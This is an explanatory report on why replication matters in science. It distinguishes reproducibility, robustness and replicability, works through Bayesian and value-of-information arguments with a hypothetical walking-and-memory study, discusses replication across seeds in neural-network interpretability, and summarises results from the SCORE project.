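# Why reproducibility testing matters in science, and why findings that fail to replicate are worth establishing

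## What it means to repeat a finding

Replication means testing an earlier scientific claim with new evidence. A psychologist who reports that a habit improves memory is claiming that it would do so again, with other people, under similar conditions, and repeating the study is the most direct way to find out whether she is right. During the 2010s, large teams of researchers systematically repeated published studies, especially in psychology and medicine, and many of the results did not replicate. Nosek, Hardwicke and colleagues (2022) note in *Replicability, Robustness, and Reproducibility in Psychological Science* that different people have described the decade as psychology's crisis, its revolution or its renaissance.

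But "repeating" a finding can mean several different checks, and a finding can pass one and fail another. A hypothetical study illustrates this.

### One study, three checks

Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether a short walk helps people memorise. She recruits 83 students and uses coin tosses to assign 43 to take a ten-minute walk and 40 to sit in a waiting room. Everyone then studies a list of 30 words and writes down as many as they can remember. Three walkers recall only about three words each, and she drops them from the data because she judges that they were not trying. That leaves 40 people in each group. The walkers average 16 words and the sitters 14, and she publishes the claim that walking before study improves recall.

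A colleague asks for her data file and analysis script, runs the script and checks whether it gives the same 16 and 14. This is a test of **reproducibility**, which means that the same analysis on the same data should give the same result. Nosek and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In a process failure, nobody can rerun the analysis, perhaps because the file is lost or the script needs software that no longer exists. In an outcome failure, the script runs but gives a different number, because either the original researcher or the person checking made an error. They cite a study in which Artner and colleagues checked 232 findings and reproduced 70%, including 18 that they could reproduce only by departing from the analysis the papers described.

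A statistician reanalyzes the same file but keeps the three walkers who hardly remembered anything, a choice that is equally defensible. The gap between the groups shrinks from two words to about one, which chance alone would often produce. The walking study has therefore failed a test of **robustness**, which checks whether other reasonable analyses of the same data give the same result. Nosek and colleagues call such a finding fragile. It may still be true, but they consider fragility a warning sign for what will happen in new data. Such differences can arise among analysts working in good faith. When Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same dataset and question, the teams' answers varied substantially.

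Both checks reuse data from the original students. If the 40 walkers happened to have better memories than the 40 sitters, recalculating will not reveal it, so someone has to recruit new people. Another laboratory sends 150 students for a walk, leaves 150 in a waiting room and finds a gap of a tenth of a word. This is a test of **replicability**, which is whether new data support the same claim, and here they do not.

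So the walking study is perfectly reproducible and does not replicate. It could also have replicated without being reproducible, if the psychologist had lost her data file and the 300 new students had remembered two more words after a walk. Real findings can also pass one check and fail another. Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, compared the three checks across claims sampled for SCORE, a large programme that tested published social science, and found correlations between them of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. Education research had the highest estimated rate of replicability of any discipline (0.63) and the lowest of reproducibility (0.25). Economics came close to the reverse, with 0.43 and 0.70. The samples within each discipline were small and the margins wide (0.32 to 0.86 for replicability in education), so the ranking of disciplines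 deserves little trust, but it seems safer to conclude that one check is a poor substitute for another.

### Authors swap the words

Other papers in this literature swap the meanings of "reproducibility" and "replicability". Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, traces the confusion to computing. Jon Claerbout, a Stanford geophysicist who was among the first to worry about whether anyone could rerun a published computation, used "reproducing" to mean running the same software on the same input. Chemists already used "reproducibility" to mean agreement between measurements made by different staff in different laboratories with different glassware. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, based its definitions on those of measurement science, so an outside group that reran an author's own code had "replicated" the result. In *New Changes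 to Badging Terminology* (2020), ACM announced that it would swap the two definitions.

Even specialists use "reproducibility" and "replicability" inconsistently. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that organised several of the best-known replication efforts, called some of them "Reproducibility Projects" although they collected new data. In *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025), the Center acknowledges this and describes the vocabulary as "kind of a mess". Baumgaertner, Devezer and colleagues (2018), in *Openness and Reproducibility*, deliberately reserve "reproducibility" for results that recur in new data.

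AI researchers use the word "reproducible" even more broadly. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) groups the work it found under that label into eight categories. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts results as reproducible if they stay stable when someone rewrites the code or changes the random choices made in an experiment.

In this report, reproducibility means getting a consistent result from the same data and the same analysis, robustness means getting one from the same data and another reasonable analysis, and replicability means getting one from new data. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) recommended this usage of reproducibility and replicability for all fields, and this report adds robustness. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a programme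 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, made the same distinctions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* notes that calling a study "replicable" can mean either just that someone could carry it out again or that it would give the same result. In this report, a finding replicates only if repeating the study gives the same result. A replication is any attempt to repeat a study, whether or not it succeeds, and a failed replication is one that did not find the original result, for any reason.

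### No replication is exact

The second walking study took place in a different town, perhaps in a different season, with other students and another experimenter reading out the instructions. Nobody can remove all such differences, and it is not always clear what removing them would mean. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) gives the example of an American study from 2009 that used President Obama as a stimulus. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The original procedure isn't enough to decide between them, because the choice depends on what about Obama mattered for the claim.

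Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, conclude from cases like this that the usual definition of replication, repeating the procedure to see whether the finding recurs, is "intuitive, easy to apply, and incorrect". In their view, calling a study a replication makes the theoretical claim that the differences between it and the original study should not matter. That claim can be wrong. But a scientist who refuses ever to make it can only say what certain people did on a certain day, since those exact conditions will never return.

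If the conditions change enough, a study tests the *generality* of the original finding, meaning how far it extends, instead of replicating it. Suppose a third team takes people in their seventies for a walk and then has them memorise faces. If the walkers do better, the psychologist will cite the result as support. If they do no better, she will probably say that the benefit is limited to young people, or to words, and go on believing her original claim about students. Nosek and Errington count a study as a replication only if either outcome would change confidence in the original claim, so a study whose negative result would not lower that confidence is a test of generality.

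The more common scheme, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, places replications on a continuum from "direct" ones, which stay close to the original study, to "conceptual" ones, which deliberately change important features of it. Nosek and Errington object that many conceptual replications can support a claim but never count against it. This seems right, and it is a good reason to prefer their criterion. But under their criterion, whether a study is a replication depends on what people believe about the effect, so two researchers can disagree about the same experiment. Worse, someone who decides only after seeing the result can dismiss every failure as "not really a replication". The remedy is to decide beforehand, though that is impossible when the outcome is already known.

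Sometimes a replication does fail because its conditions differed from the original's. Otto Loewi, who shared the 1936 Nobel Prize in medicine, showed with frog hearts that the vagus nerve acts by releasing a chemical. Later attempts to repeat the experiment failed, including some of his own. Nosek and Errington attribute the failures to the time of year. Loewi had used winter frogs, and the frog heart's sensitivity to the chemical is different in summer, which makes the effect far harder to demonstrate. Season was a **boundary condition**, a circumstance outside which a real effect no longer appears. Physiologists had counted experiments on summer frogs as replications of Loewi's until they learned that the season mattered.

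### Some statistics

To judge whether a new result matches an old one, researchers need to compare their sizes and allow for chance. An **effect size** measures how large a difference or relationship is on a scale that can be compared across studies. If students' scores in the walking study typically fall about four words from the average (a standard deviation of four), a difference of two words is an effect size of 0.5. Another common measure is the correlation coefficient *r*, which ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

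The **false-positive rate** is how often a test shows an effect when there is none. Many fields accept 5% by convention, so if walking did nothing, about one walking study in twenty would still show an effect.

**Power** is the probability that a test will detect a real effect of a given size. With 40 students in each group and a true effect size of 0.5, power is about 60%. Even if the psychologist were entirely right, about four in ten faithful repetitions of her study at its original size would miss the effect. With 150 students in each group, power rises to about 99%.

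**Publication bias** means that positive results are published more often than negative ones. If twenty laboratories test a walk that has no effect, one of them will probably find a benefit by chance, and that may be the only result published.

Statistical power also helps determine whether a failed attempt is enough to show that a finding does not replicate. If the second laboratory had used 40 students per group and found no benefit, the psychologist could reasonably have given the result little weight. But it used 150 per group and found a gap of a tenth of a word. With the same spread of scores, those data are hard to reconcile with a benefit much above one word, and she had claimed a benefit of two. The second laboratory has therefore shown that an effect of the size she reported does not replicate among similar students under similar conditions.

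### Findings about the inside of a neural network

The same questions arise in **interpretability**, a much younger field that tries to find out what computer programs called neural networks have learned and why they behave as they do. A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Training on data, rather than a programmer, sets the many adjustable numbers, or parameters, that govern those steps. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, observe that people therefore specify how such a model learns but not what it learns. The numbers the network computes internally for a particular input are its **activations**. In their illustration of a simple finding, one unit in the network, a neuron, has a large activation whenever the word "blue" appears in the text and stays near zero otherwise. When researchers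 change that activation by hand, the output shifts towards blue-related ideas or away from them, and they conclude that the neuron stands for blue.

That conclusion is about the activations of one trained network, and the same code and data could have produced many others. Training starts from random parameter values and usually goes through the data in a random order. A single number, the **random seed**, fixes both. A network trained with another seed may perform just as well with different numbers inside it. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, therefore describes each network studied as an "instance", defined by its design, starting parameters and training data, and asks what justifies applying a claim about one instance to another.

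Much interpretability research looks for circuits, sets of network parts that together carry out some behaviour. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of this work examines a single model. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, a much-studied early language model, they typically do not know whether it would exist under a different seed. Cost is part of the reason. *Pythia* (2023), a family of language models built for research, included one copy of each model because 25 seeds would have cost about 10 million dollars in computing. *PolyPythias* (2025) extended the family to ten seeds at each of five sizes, so for those models anyone can now look for the blue neuron's counterpart in nine other networks.

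Suppose someone looks for the neuron and finds it in three of the nine cases. The person who found the original was presumably hoping for all nine. The claim to examine is that researchers should want to learn which patterns replicate and which do not, and should want the answer before knowing what it will be. A stronger claim is that a finding shown not to replicate is worth as much as one that does. That is much less obvious, and it could be true of only some findings.

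## What each outcome of a replication tells a researcher

A psychologist who sets out to repeat the study of walking and memory does not know whether it will replicate, but three premises support wanting to find out. First, either result should change how much she believes the claim. Second, before she has the result, the increase in belief she expects from a success equals the decrease she expects from a failure, when each is weighted by its probability. Third, by her own estimates, free information never makes her decisions worse on average, and it improves them if some result would change her choice. A failure may still be worth more or less to her than a success, depending on how strongly she believed the claim beforehand and what she would do with the answer.

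### Both results have to count

The first premise is Nosek and Errington's criterion for calling a study a replication, which requires a commitment in advance to take every outcome seriously. They call this requirement a symmetry, but they do not mean that a success must raise confidence as much as a failure lowers it. How much a result changes people's confidence depends on the evidence they already have.

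Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches, described in 1631 how their trials worked. Courts took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but also a good one, since witches try to appear virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as proof too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI, retells this in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) and argues that the courts' reasoning violated the rules of probability as well as being unfair. If a good life is evidence that a woman is a witch, a wicked life has to be evidence that she is not.

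A psychologist reasons like the court if she would count a successful replication of her study as support but blame a failed one on the other laboratory's students. She can do this without noticing because she only ever sees one of the two results.

### A claim that starts at 10%

Counting correct and incorrect results shows how much each result should change a researcher's confidence. *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* (2018) gives the example of a field that tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. The tests have 80% power and a false-positive rate of 5%, so they detect 80 of the 100 true hypotheses and wrongly report an effect for 45 of the 900 false ones. That makes 125 positive results, 80 of them correct, so a positive result has a 64% chance of being true. Many people would guess 95%, because they confuse the share of false hypotheses that pass the test with the share of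 passing hypotheses that are false.

Suppose that other laboratories repeat all 125 positive studies, with the same power and the same false-positive rate. Of the 80 true claims, 64 replicate and 16 fail. Of the 45 false ones, about 2 replicate and 43 fail. So 64 of the 66 claims that replicate are true (97%), as are 16 of the 59 that fail (27%). A successful replication therefore raises the probability that a claim is true from 64% to 97%, and a failed one lowers it to 27%.

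The same calculation is quicker with odds. A success is 16 times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false (80% against 5%), a ratio called the **likelihood ratio**. Bayes' rule updates the odds on a claim by multiplying them by this ratio. The claim began at odds of 1 to 9. The original study raised them to 16 to 9 (a probability of 64%), and a successful replication raises them to 256 to 9 (97%). A failure has a probability of 20% if the claim is true and 95% if it is false, so it divides the odds by only 4.75. Success is the stronger evidence in this example because the test misses a real effect one time in five but gives a positive result for a false claim only one time in twenty. With 95% power, the two results would be equally strong, each shifting the odds by a factor of 19.

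The 10% starting point is an assumption, and a lot hangs on it. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, put the calculation into a formula. If R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those a field tests, the chance that a positive result is true is

(power × R) / (power × R + false-positive rate)

With R at 1 to 9, this gives the same 64%. A positive result is more likely true than false only if power × R is greater than the false-positive rate, and in some fields it is far smaller. Ioannidis imagines a search, with 60% power, through 100,000 gene variants for the ten or so that affect the risk of schizophrenia. When a variant just passes the test, its chance of being one of the ten rises about twelvefold, from about 0.01% to roughly 0.12%. Selective analysis and reporting would lower the figure further. He estimates that a positive result from a good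 randomised trial of a treatment that had an even chance of working is true about 85% of the time.

Other researchers think Ioannidis was too pessimistic. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a comment also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agree that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but they argue that his proof is partly circular because his model treats even large and careful studies as modest evidence. Ioannidis (2007) replied under the same title that even without bias, a positive result would probably have less than a 50% chance of being true in most research that is neither randomised nor large. *A counterview of 'An investigation of the false discovery rate'* (2015) disputes the 10% figure. If a scientist's hypotheses are right 55% of the time, which does not seem far-fetched for someone who knows her subject, a single positive result has only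 about a 5% chance of being false.

All of these calculations also assume that a hypothesis is either true or false, a simplification that *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022) describes. In reality, a walk might help by two words, by half a word or by almost nothing. The percentages are best read as the chance that there is an effect of roughly the size claimed.

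Replication can make an unlikely claim credible, but not if the claim was too unlikely to begin with. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) calculated the probability that a claim is true after ten studies have tested it. With 80% power and one true hypothesis for every ten false ones, three or more positive results make the claim 90% likely to be true. With one true hypothesis for every ten thousand false ones, the same results leave the probability below 1%. They cite a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 links studied at least three times had replicated consistently. They warn that replication provides the calculated benefit only if laboratories report every result, as their calculations assume.

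### The expected rise equals the expected fall

From 64%, a successful replication raises the probability by 33 percentage points and a failed one lowers it by 37. The failure causes the larger change but is slightly less likely, with a 47% chance against 53% for a success. The two changes match when each is multiplied by its probability, since 0.53 × 0.33 and 0.47 × 0.37 both come to about 0.17.

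This is no accident of the numbers. A researcher's belief before the replication has to equal the average of the beliefs she might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely she is to end up with each:

P(true) = P(true | success) × P(success) + P(true | failure) × P(failure)

The bar means "given". Each term on the right is the probability that the claim is true *and* the replication turns out a certain way. The replication must either succeed or fail, so together the terms cover every case in which the claim is true. In the field of 125 positive results, the 64 true claims that replicate and the 16 that fail to replicate add up to the 80 true claims.

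Yudkowsky named this rule conservation of expected evidence, but the rule is much older than the name. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) prove it in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* and list philosophers and statisticians who stated versions of it decades earlier. They call it redundant reflection because merely imagining possible results gives nobody new information, so it should not change what anyone believes. If the psychologist expects a replication to leave her more confident on average, she has made a mistake and should already be more confident. Yudkowsky concludes that a researcher can look for evidence to test a theory, but never to confirm it.

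So before the result is in, the expected rise in belief equals the expected fall, and in that sense the two outcomes matter equally. This holds for any claim, any test and any starting belief. But these are averages, and the actual result may move belief much further than the opposite result would have, as the table shows for a replication with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate.

| Belief before | Chance of success | Belief after a success | Belief after a failure |
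|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5% | 64% | 2% |
| 60% | 50% | 96% | 24% |
| 64% | 53% | 97% | 27% |
| 95% | 76% | 99.7% | 80% |

In general, the result the psychologist expected less will change her confidence more. If she was 95% sure of the claim, a success raises her confidence by less than five percentage points and a failure lowers it by fifteen. If she gave the claim a 10% chance, a success adds 54 points and a failure subtracts only eight. The changes are the same size when she thinks success and failure are equally likely, which for this test happens when she is 60% sure of the claim. Metodiev and colleagues give an example with a run of yes-or-no trials. After five successes in a row, an analyst who began undecided is 84% sure that the chance of success is not one half. A sixth success, which he thinks is 80% likely, would raise his confidence by about 6 points, and a failure would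 lower it by about 24.

A failed replication would therefore change a researcher's belief more than a successful one if the finding is in textbooks, but less if the finding is a long shot. This gives some support for treating the two outcomes as equals, since neither is always more informative. Some replications are still more informative than others. If the psychologist is 95% confident in a finding, she should expect a replication to move her belief by about 7 points on average, up or down. If she is 64% confident, she should expect it to move by about 35 points.

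If the researcher starts with a 64% probability that the claim is true, a successful replication makes her nearly certain of it, while a failed one still leaves more than one chance in four that it is true. A second failure would lower that to about 7%. One failed replication of ordinary power therefore falls well short of showing that a finding does not replicate.

The equation bears on Nosek and Errington's complaint about conceptual replications, because if a study's failure would leave belief in a claim exactly where it was, so would its success. Take the team that tests people in their seventies on their memory for faces. Suppose this very different study has a 20% chance of finding a benefit if walking really helps students memorise words, and the usual 5% chance if walking doesn't help them. From 64%, a success would raise belief in the original claim to 88%, and a failure would lower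 it to 60%. A psychologist who says that the failure has no bearing on the claim about students is treating a four-point drop as zero. That is forgivable once, but if she does it after each of ten such failures, she has ignored most of the evidence against her. The example also suggests that replications and tests of generality differ in degree, and that Nosek and Errington's criterion works best as a question about how much a failure would count.

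### Why she should want to know

The psychologist can have good reason to run a replication even if she expects, on average, to end up exactly as confident as she is now. The usual argument for this comes from a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good, written in response to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability that takes more facts into account. Good proved that a person who can make a free observation before choosing can never expect to do worse by making it, and can expect to do better unless the same choice would be best whatever the observation showed. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that others had reached this result earlier, including Frank Ramsey, in a note he never published, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, in a 1931 paper.

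For example, a school might be deciding whether to have its pupils walk for ten minutes before lessons. The walks would gain the school $10,000 if they help pupils learn, and cost it $10,000 in lost teaching time if they don't. The school thinks there is a 64% chance that they help. If it decides now, its expected gain from the walks is 0.64 × $10,000 − 0.36 × $10,000 = $2,800, compared with nothing if it leaves things as they are, so it starts the walks.

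If the school can first see the result of a replication for free, it will start the walks after a success and drop the idea after a failure. The chance that the replication succeeds and walking really helps is 0.64 × 0.80, or 0.512, and the chance that it succeeds although walking does not help is 0.36 × 0.05, or 0.018. The school's expected gain is therefore 0.512 × $10,000 − 0.018 × $10,000 = $4,940. Waiting for the replication is worth $2,140, even though a failure would sometimes lead the school to give up walks that work.

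The general proof follows the same lines. A person who waits for the result can pick the best option for each possible result, and her expected payoff is the average of their payoffs. She can always do at least as well as someone who does not wait and has to pick one option to cover every result, because she can pick that same option whatever the result. The philosopher Brian Skyrms observes that the formulas for the two cases differ only in the order of two operations, averaging and choosing the best.

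The theorem assumes that the observation requires no resources and that the researcher will revise her beliefs correctly in response. Someone who would dismiss any failed replication gains nothing from one. When those assumptions hold, the theorem gives a researcher a reason to want the result, whatever it turns out to be, and that reason applies equally if she hopes for a success.

### Can anyone build on a failure?

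A researcher might accept all of this and still prefer successful replications. If walking does improve memory, the psychologist can go on to ask how long the walk should be, whether cycling works too and what happens in the brain. If it doesn't, she has one fewer thing to study. Countless hypotheses about memory are false, and ruling out one of them seems like little to learn from months of work.

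This is right for a hypothesis that nobody believed, because lowering its probability from 10% to 2% changes nobody's plans. A published finding is different, since other people have started to rely on it. The school's $2,140 comes entirely from the possibility of failure, because a success would leave its plans unchanged, while a failure would save it from a policy that would probably have wasted its pupils' time.

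A more cautious school would value the replication only because it might succeed. Suppose this school would have to hire staff to supervise the walks and would lose $40,000 if they did not help. At 64% confidence that they help, it would not start them. A failed replication would leave that decision unchanged, but a successful one would persuade it to go ahead, which makes the replication worth $4,400 to the school. If the first school had been 95% sure, the replication would have been worth nothing to it, because it would still have been 80% sure after a failure and would have started the walks anyway. A failure can therefore greatly reduce confidence in a finding without changing what anyone does.

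Whether a failed replication is worth as much as a successful one depends on what people would have done without the result. Learning that a claim fails helps people who would otherwise have acted on it, as researchers who plan to build on a finding usually would. Learning that it holds helps people who would otherwise have held back.

Davis-Stober, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025), in *How can we make sound replication decisions?*, wonder whether a quicker disproof of the fraudulent claim that vaccines cause autism might have reduced the distrust of vaccines that followed. They also cite Ioannidis's argument that a discovery nobody replicates can have negative value if it misleads later researchers into wasted work.

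A successful replication is not always something to build on, either. Davis-Stober and colleagues discuss an objection by the philosopher Uljana Feest, who thinks that replication is overrated because researchers often do not know which features of an experiment produce its result. Her example is the Mozart effect, a reported short-term improvement in spatial reasoning after listening to a Mozart sonata. Later work found that the improvement was much smaller than first reported and came from the lift in mood and alertness that upbeat music can bring, which other music, or something other than music, could also produce. Someone who had simply repeated the original experiment and found the improvement again could have kept believing that it depended on Mozart. Feest would rather have researchers vary the conditions systematically. Her objection seems a good reason to do more than repeat a study,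 but researchers should still repeat it, since there is little point in asking which part of the music matters if the improvement was never there.

### Choosing what to repeat

Good's theorem applies to free information, but replications cost money. In *What to Replicate?* (2018), Isager considers a researcher with limited resources who can pay either to repeat an earlier study or to run a new one. Isager, van Aert and colleagues (2021) report in *Deciding What to Replicate* that when the Dutch national science funder set aside 3 million euros for replications, it could fund only about 10% of the proposals, although reviewers had rated many of them highly.

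If the replication costs $15,000, the school should not pay for it to gain $2,140. But eight schools facing the same choice would together gain $17,120 from a single replication. Checking a claim is easier to justify when more people would act on it.

Isager and colleagues turn this into a rule for choosing which claims to replicate. They define a claim's replication value as the value of knowing for certain whether it is true, multiplied by how uncertain it is now. They illustrate this with an uncertainty scale that runs from 0, when the probability of the claim is 0% or 100%, to 1, when it is 50%. A claim at 64% scores 0.72 and a claim at 95% scores 0.10, so if the two matter equally, the claim at 64% should be replicated first. By this rule, nobody should fund twenty more repetitions just to confirm the Stroop effect, the finding that people are slow to name the colour of ink when the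 word spells a different colour. The effect is important, but hundreds of psychology classes repeat it every year, so little uncertainty remains. Claims that are very uncertain but not worth knowing about also have low replication value. Researchers should consider cost too. Given three equally valuable candidates, a researcher who can afford either one expensive replication or two cheap ones should run the two cheap ones.

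The model assigns the same value to certainty that a claim is false as to certainty that it is true. This is close to the strong thesis that failures are worth as much as successes, but here it is an assumption. Isager and colleagues mention in a note that someone might want to value the two differently, and the case of the schools shows that people often should.

Value and uncertainty are both hard to measure. Citation counts are a common stand-in for value, but people may cite a study as a bad example, as FORRT warns in *Choosing the Target Study*, a chapter from a handbook on replication. Another way to choose studies is a market in which people bet on which ones will replicate, as in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2024). In practice, researchers already seem to consider both value and uncertainty. Isager found that 68 of 85 published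 replications gave a reason for their choice of study. Fifty-two mentioned the value of the topic and 51 the uncertainty of the evidence, while 16 mentioned the researchers' own interests and only four the cost.

However, the rule can only rank replications against each other. Isager and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot compare a replication with a new study, which was the comparison the objection was about. The rule also assumes that repeating a study would clear up the doubt, which it won't do if the doubt comes from a badly designed experiment and the replication uses the same design.

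Davis-Stober and colleagues make the harder comparison, and their answer depends on the researcher's goal. They contrast two deliberately exaggerated attitudes to the scientific literature. Someone who sees it as a "Book of Truths" thinks every published claim should be reliable enough for an outsider to use, whatever the expense. If it is instead a "Book of Conversations", papers are how scientists exchange ideas, and many of those ideas will turn out to be wrong. The first attitude makes sense before billions of people receive a new vaccine. Early trials are small and a mistaken estimate of side effects could harm a great many people, so large repeated trials are worth the cost.

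A good theory makes several predictions. Once an experiment has confirmed one of them, Davis-Stober and colleagues argue, testing another will often reveal more about the theory than repeating the experiment would. Suppose the psychologist thinks that walking helps because it makes people more alert. She could repeat her study, or she could test whether a cold shower also helps. If it does, she has learned something about her theory that another walking study could not have shown her. If it doesn't, she won't know whether the theory is wrong about showers or whether walking never helped in the first place, and repeating the walking study becomes the better choice.

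## How often published findings replicate

About half of published findings in the social and behavioural sciences replicate, so whether a randomly chosen finding will replicate is about as uncertain as it could be. Replications are most worth running when their outcome is uncertain.

### The SCORE project

The best evidence comes from SCORE. Adam Russell, then a programme manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted something like a credit score for science so that officials could tell which findings were safe to base a policy on (The New York Times, 2026). To build one, his teams first had to learn which findings hold up. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that 865 researchers took part. They sampled claims from 3,900 papers that 62 journals published between 2009 and 2018, in fields from criminology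 to marketing.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, by Tyner and colleagues, reports attempts to replicate 164 of these papers. Teams collected new data for 98 of them. For the other 66, they found existing data that the original researchers had not used. Before each study began, independent reviewers critiqued the team's plan, as did at least one of the original authors if any were willing. The replications had a median sample of 545, compared with 206 in the original studies, and a median power of 99.6% to detect an effect of the original size.

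Counting each paper once, 49.3% replicated, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern as the original. Another 40.4% showed no significant effect, and 9.7% showed a significant effect with an opposing pattern.

Chance explains little of this. Average power was 97% for the replications with new data and 87% for those with existing data, so roughly 93% of the papers should have replicated if every original estimate had been accurate. The 9.7% is also higher than chance would produce, since a simple comparison of two groups that do not differ gives a significant result in the wrong direction about 2.5% of the time. Some of these effects probably do run the other way in the new data, which is more surprising than finding no effect.

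The way the 164 papers were selected may have skewed these figures. The project drew its sample at random, but the teams chose studies from 1,500 eligible papers based on whether they had the money and expertise to repeat them. Costly studies may replicate either more often or less often than cheap ones, and SCORE's data are not enough to determine which.

### Thirteen ways to count a success

The 49.3% rate depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen definitions and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median that was also 49.3%.

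The walking study shows how the same data can meet one definition of replication and fail another. The original psychologist found a gap of 2 words with 40 students per group. Her 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps that fit her data reasonably well, runs from 0.2 to 3.8 words. The second laboratory, with 150 per group, found a gap of 0.1, with an interval from −0.8 to 1.0. Suppose a bigger laboratory tests 500 per group and finds a gap of 0.6, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.1. The table applies six of the thirteen definitions to both replications.

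| A replication succeeds if | SCORE papers that passed | 150 per group, gap of 0.1 | 500 per group, gap of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the old and new data combined show a significant effect | 75% | No | Yes |
| the new effect is not significantly smaller than one the original study had a one-in-three chance of detecting | 69% | No | No |
| the new effect lies in the range to expect from the original, allowing for the imprecision of both studies | 51% | Yes | Yes |
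| the new effect is significant, with the same pattern | 49% | No | Yes |
| the new effect lies within the original's confidence interval | 39% | No | Yes |
| the original effect lies within the replication's confidence interval | 29% | No | No |

The highest replication rate comes from pooling the original data with the new. Every original result in SCORE was positive, so pooling favors success and is not an independent test. The lowest rate comes from counting a replication as successful only if its interval contains the original estimate. This method treats the original estimate as exact, and a large replication has a narrow interval that the estimate can easily fall outside. A replication that found a much larger effect than the original would also count as a failure.

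In the third row, the second laboratory found a gap of nearly zero, but the result still counts as a replication. The original study was so small that a gap of nearly zero is within the range one might expect from a repetition, so by this definition an imprecise finding is easier to replicate than a precise one.

Tyner and colleagues do not say which criterion is best. The ordinary one, a significant result with the same pattern, seems a fair test of whether an effect showed up again, and when members of the project judged the results themselves, they almost always agreed with it. But under that criterion the laboratory with 500 per group would count as a success, although the benefit it found is less than a third of what the psychologist claimed. A school deciding whether to give up ten minutes of teaching might care more about that shortfall than about whether the result counts as a replication.

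### Why the effects shrank

Comparing effect sizes avoids having to choose a cutoff between successful and failed replications. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes along with variation in the other, so the typical finding accounted for about 6% of the variation in the original studies and about 1% in the replications. Four papers in five had a smaller effect when replicated.

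Some of this decline would have happened even if every researcher had done everything right. Suppose that walking really does help, by 1.2 words. With 40 students per group, a result is significant only if the gap between groups is about 1.8 words or more, which happens in about one study in four. The average benefit in those studies is 2.3 words, nearly twice the true benefit. Anyone who repeats one of them should expect to find about 1.2. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it affects any project that, like SCORE, picks only positive results to repeat.

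SCORE's own choice of claims added little to the selection for significant results, because most of that selection had happened before the papers were published. When the team extracted every claim from 200 papers, significant or not, 89.6% of the 3,066 claims were significant.

A rough calculation suggests that selection can't account for the whole drop. In a study with 206 participants, the median sample size of the original studies, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, the significant estimates will average about 0.18, well short of 0.25. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the medians come from very different studies and selection inflates estimates more in small studies. But something else probably contributed, and the choices researchers make when they analyse their data are one candidate.

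### Checking the original data

In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of analytical choices. They took one claim from each of 100 papers and gave each claim's original data to at least five analysts, who worked independently and analysed it however they thought best. The 457 analysts produced 504 reanalyses.

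Only 34% of the new estimates fell within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. This standard is strict, because a reanalysis of the walking study would have to find a gap between 1.8 and 2.2 words to meet it. Within 0.2 standard deviations, the figure was 57%. The analysts' conclusions varied less than their estimates. Of the reanalyses, 74% supported the original claim, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. However, all the analysts agreed with the original paper on only 34 of the 100 claims.

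Analysts who rated themselves as more expert disagreed with the original papers just as often as the others, so incompetence doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Disagreement was also no less common when samples were large. The kind of study did seem to matter. Every analyst agreed with the original paper on nearly half of the claims from experiments, compared with fewer than a third of those from observational data, where a researcher has more decisions to make.

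The reanalyses also tended to give smaller effects, with a median of 0.35 standard deviations against 0.43 in the papers. The original researchers may have favoured analyses that made their effects look large, or the analysts may have favoured ones that made them look small. If the original researchers did so, some of the shrinkage in replications comes from the analysis of the original data. Aczel and colleagues probably made the literature look more robust than it is, because they left out papers whose results SCORE had tried and failed to reproduce. They also let the analysts read the original paper, which may have steered some of them towards its methods.

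Reproducibility ought to be the easiest of the three checks to pass. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) began with 600 papers but could get the original authors' data for only 144. For another 38, they obtained source data, such as census records, to rebuild the dataset from. They assessed 143 papers and reproduced 54% precisely and 74% at least approximately. Approximate reproduction meant coming within 15% of the original effects or within 0.05 of the original *p*-values (a *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect).

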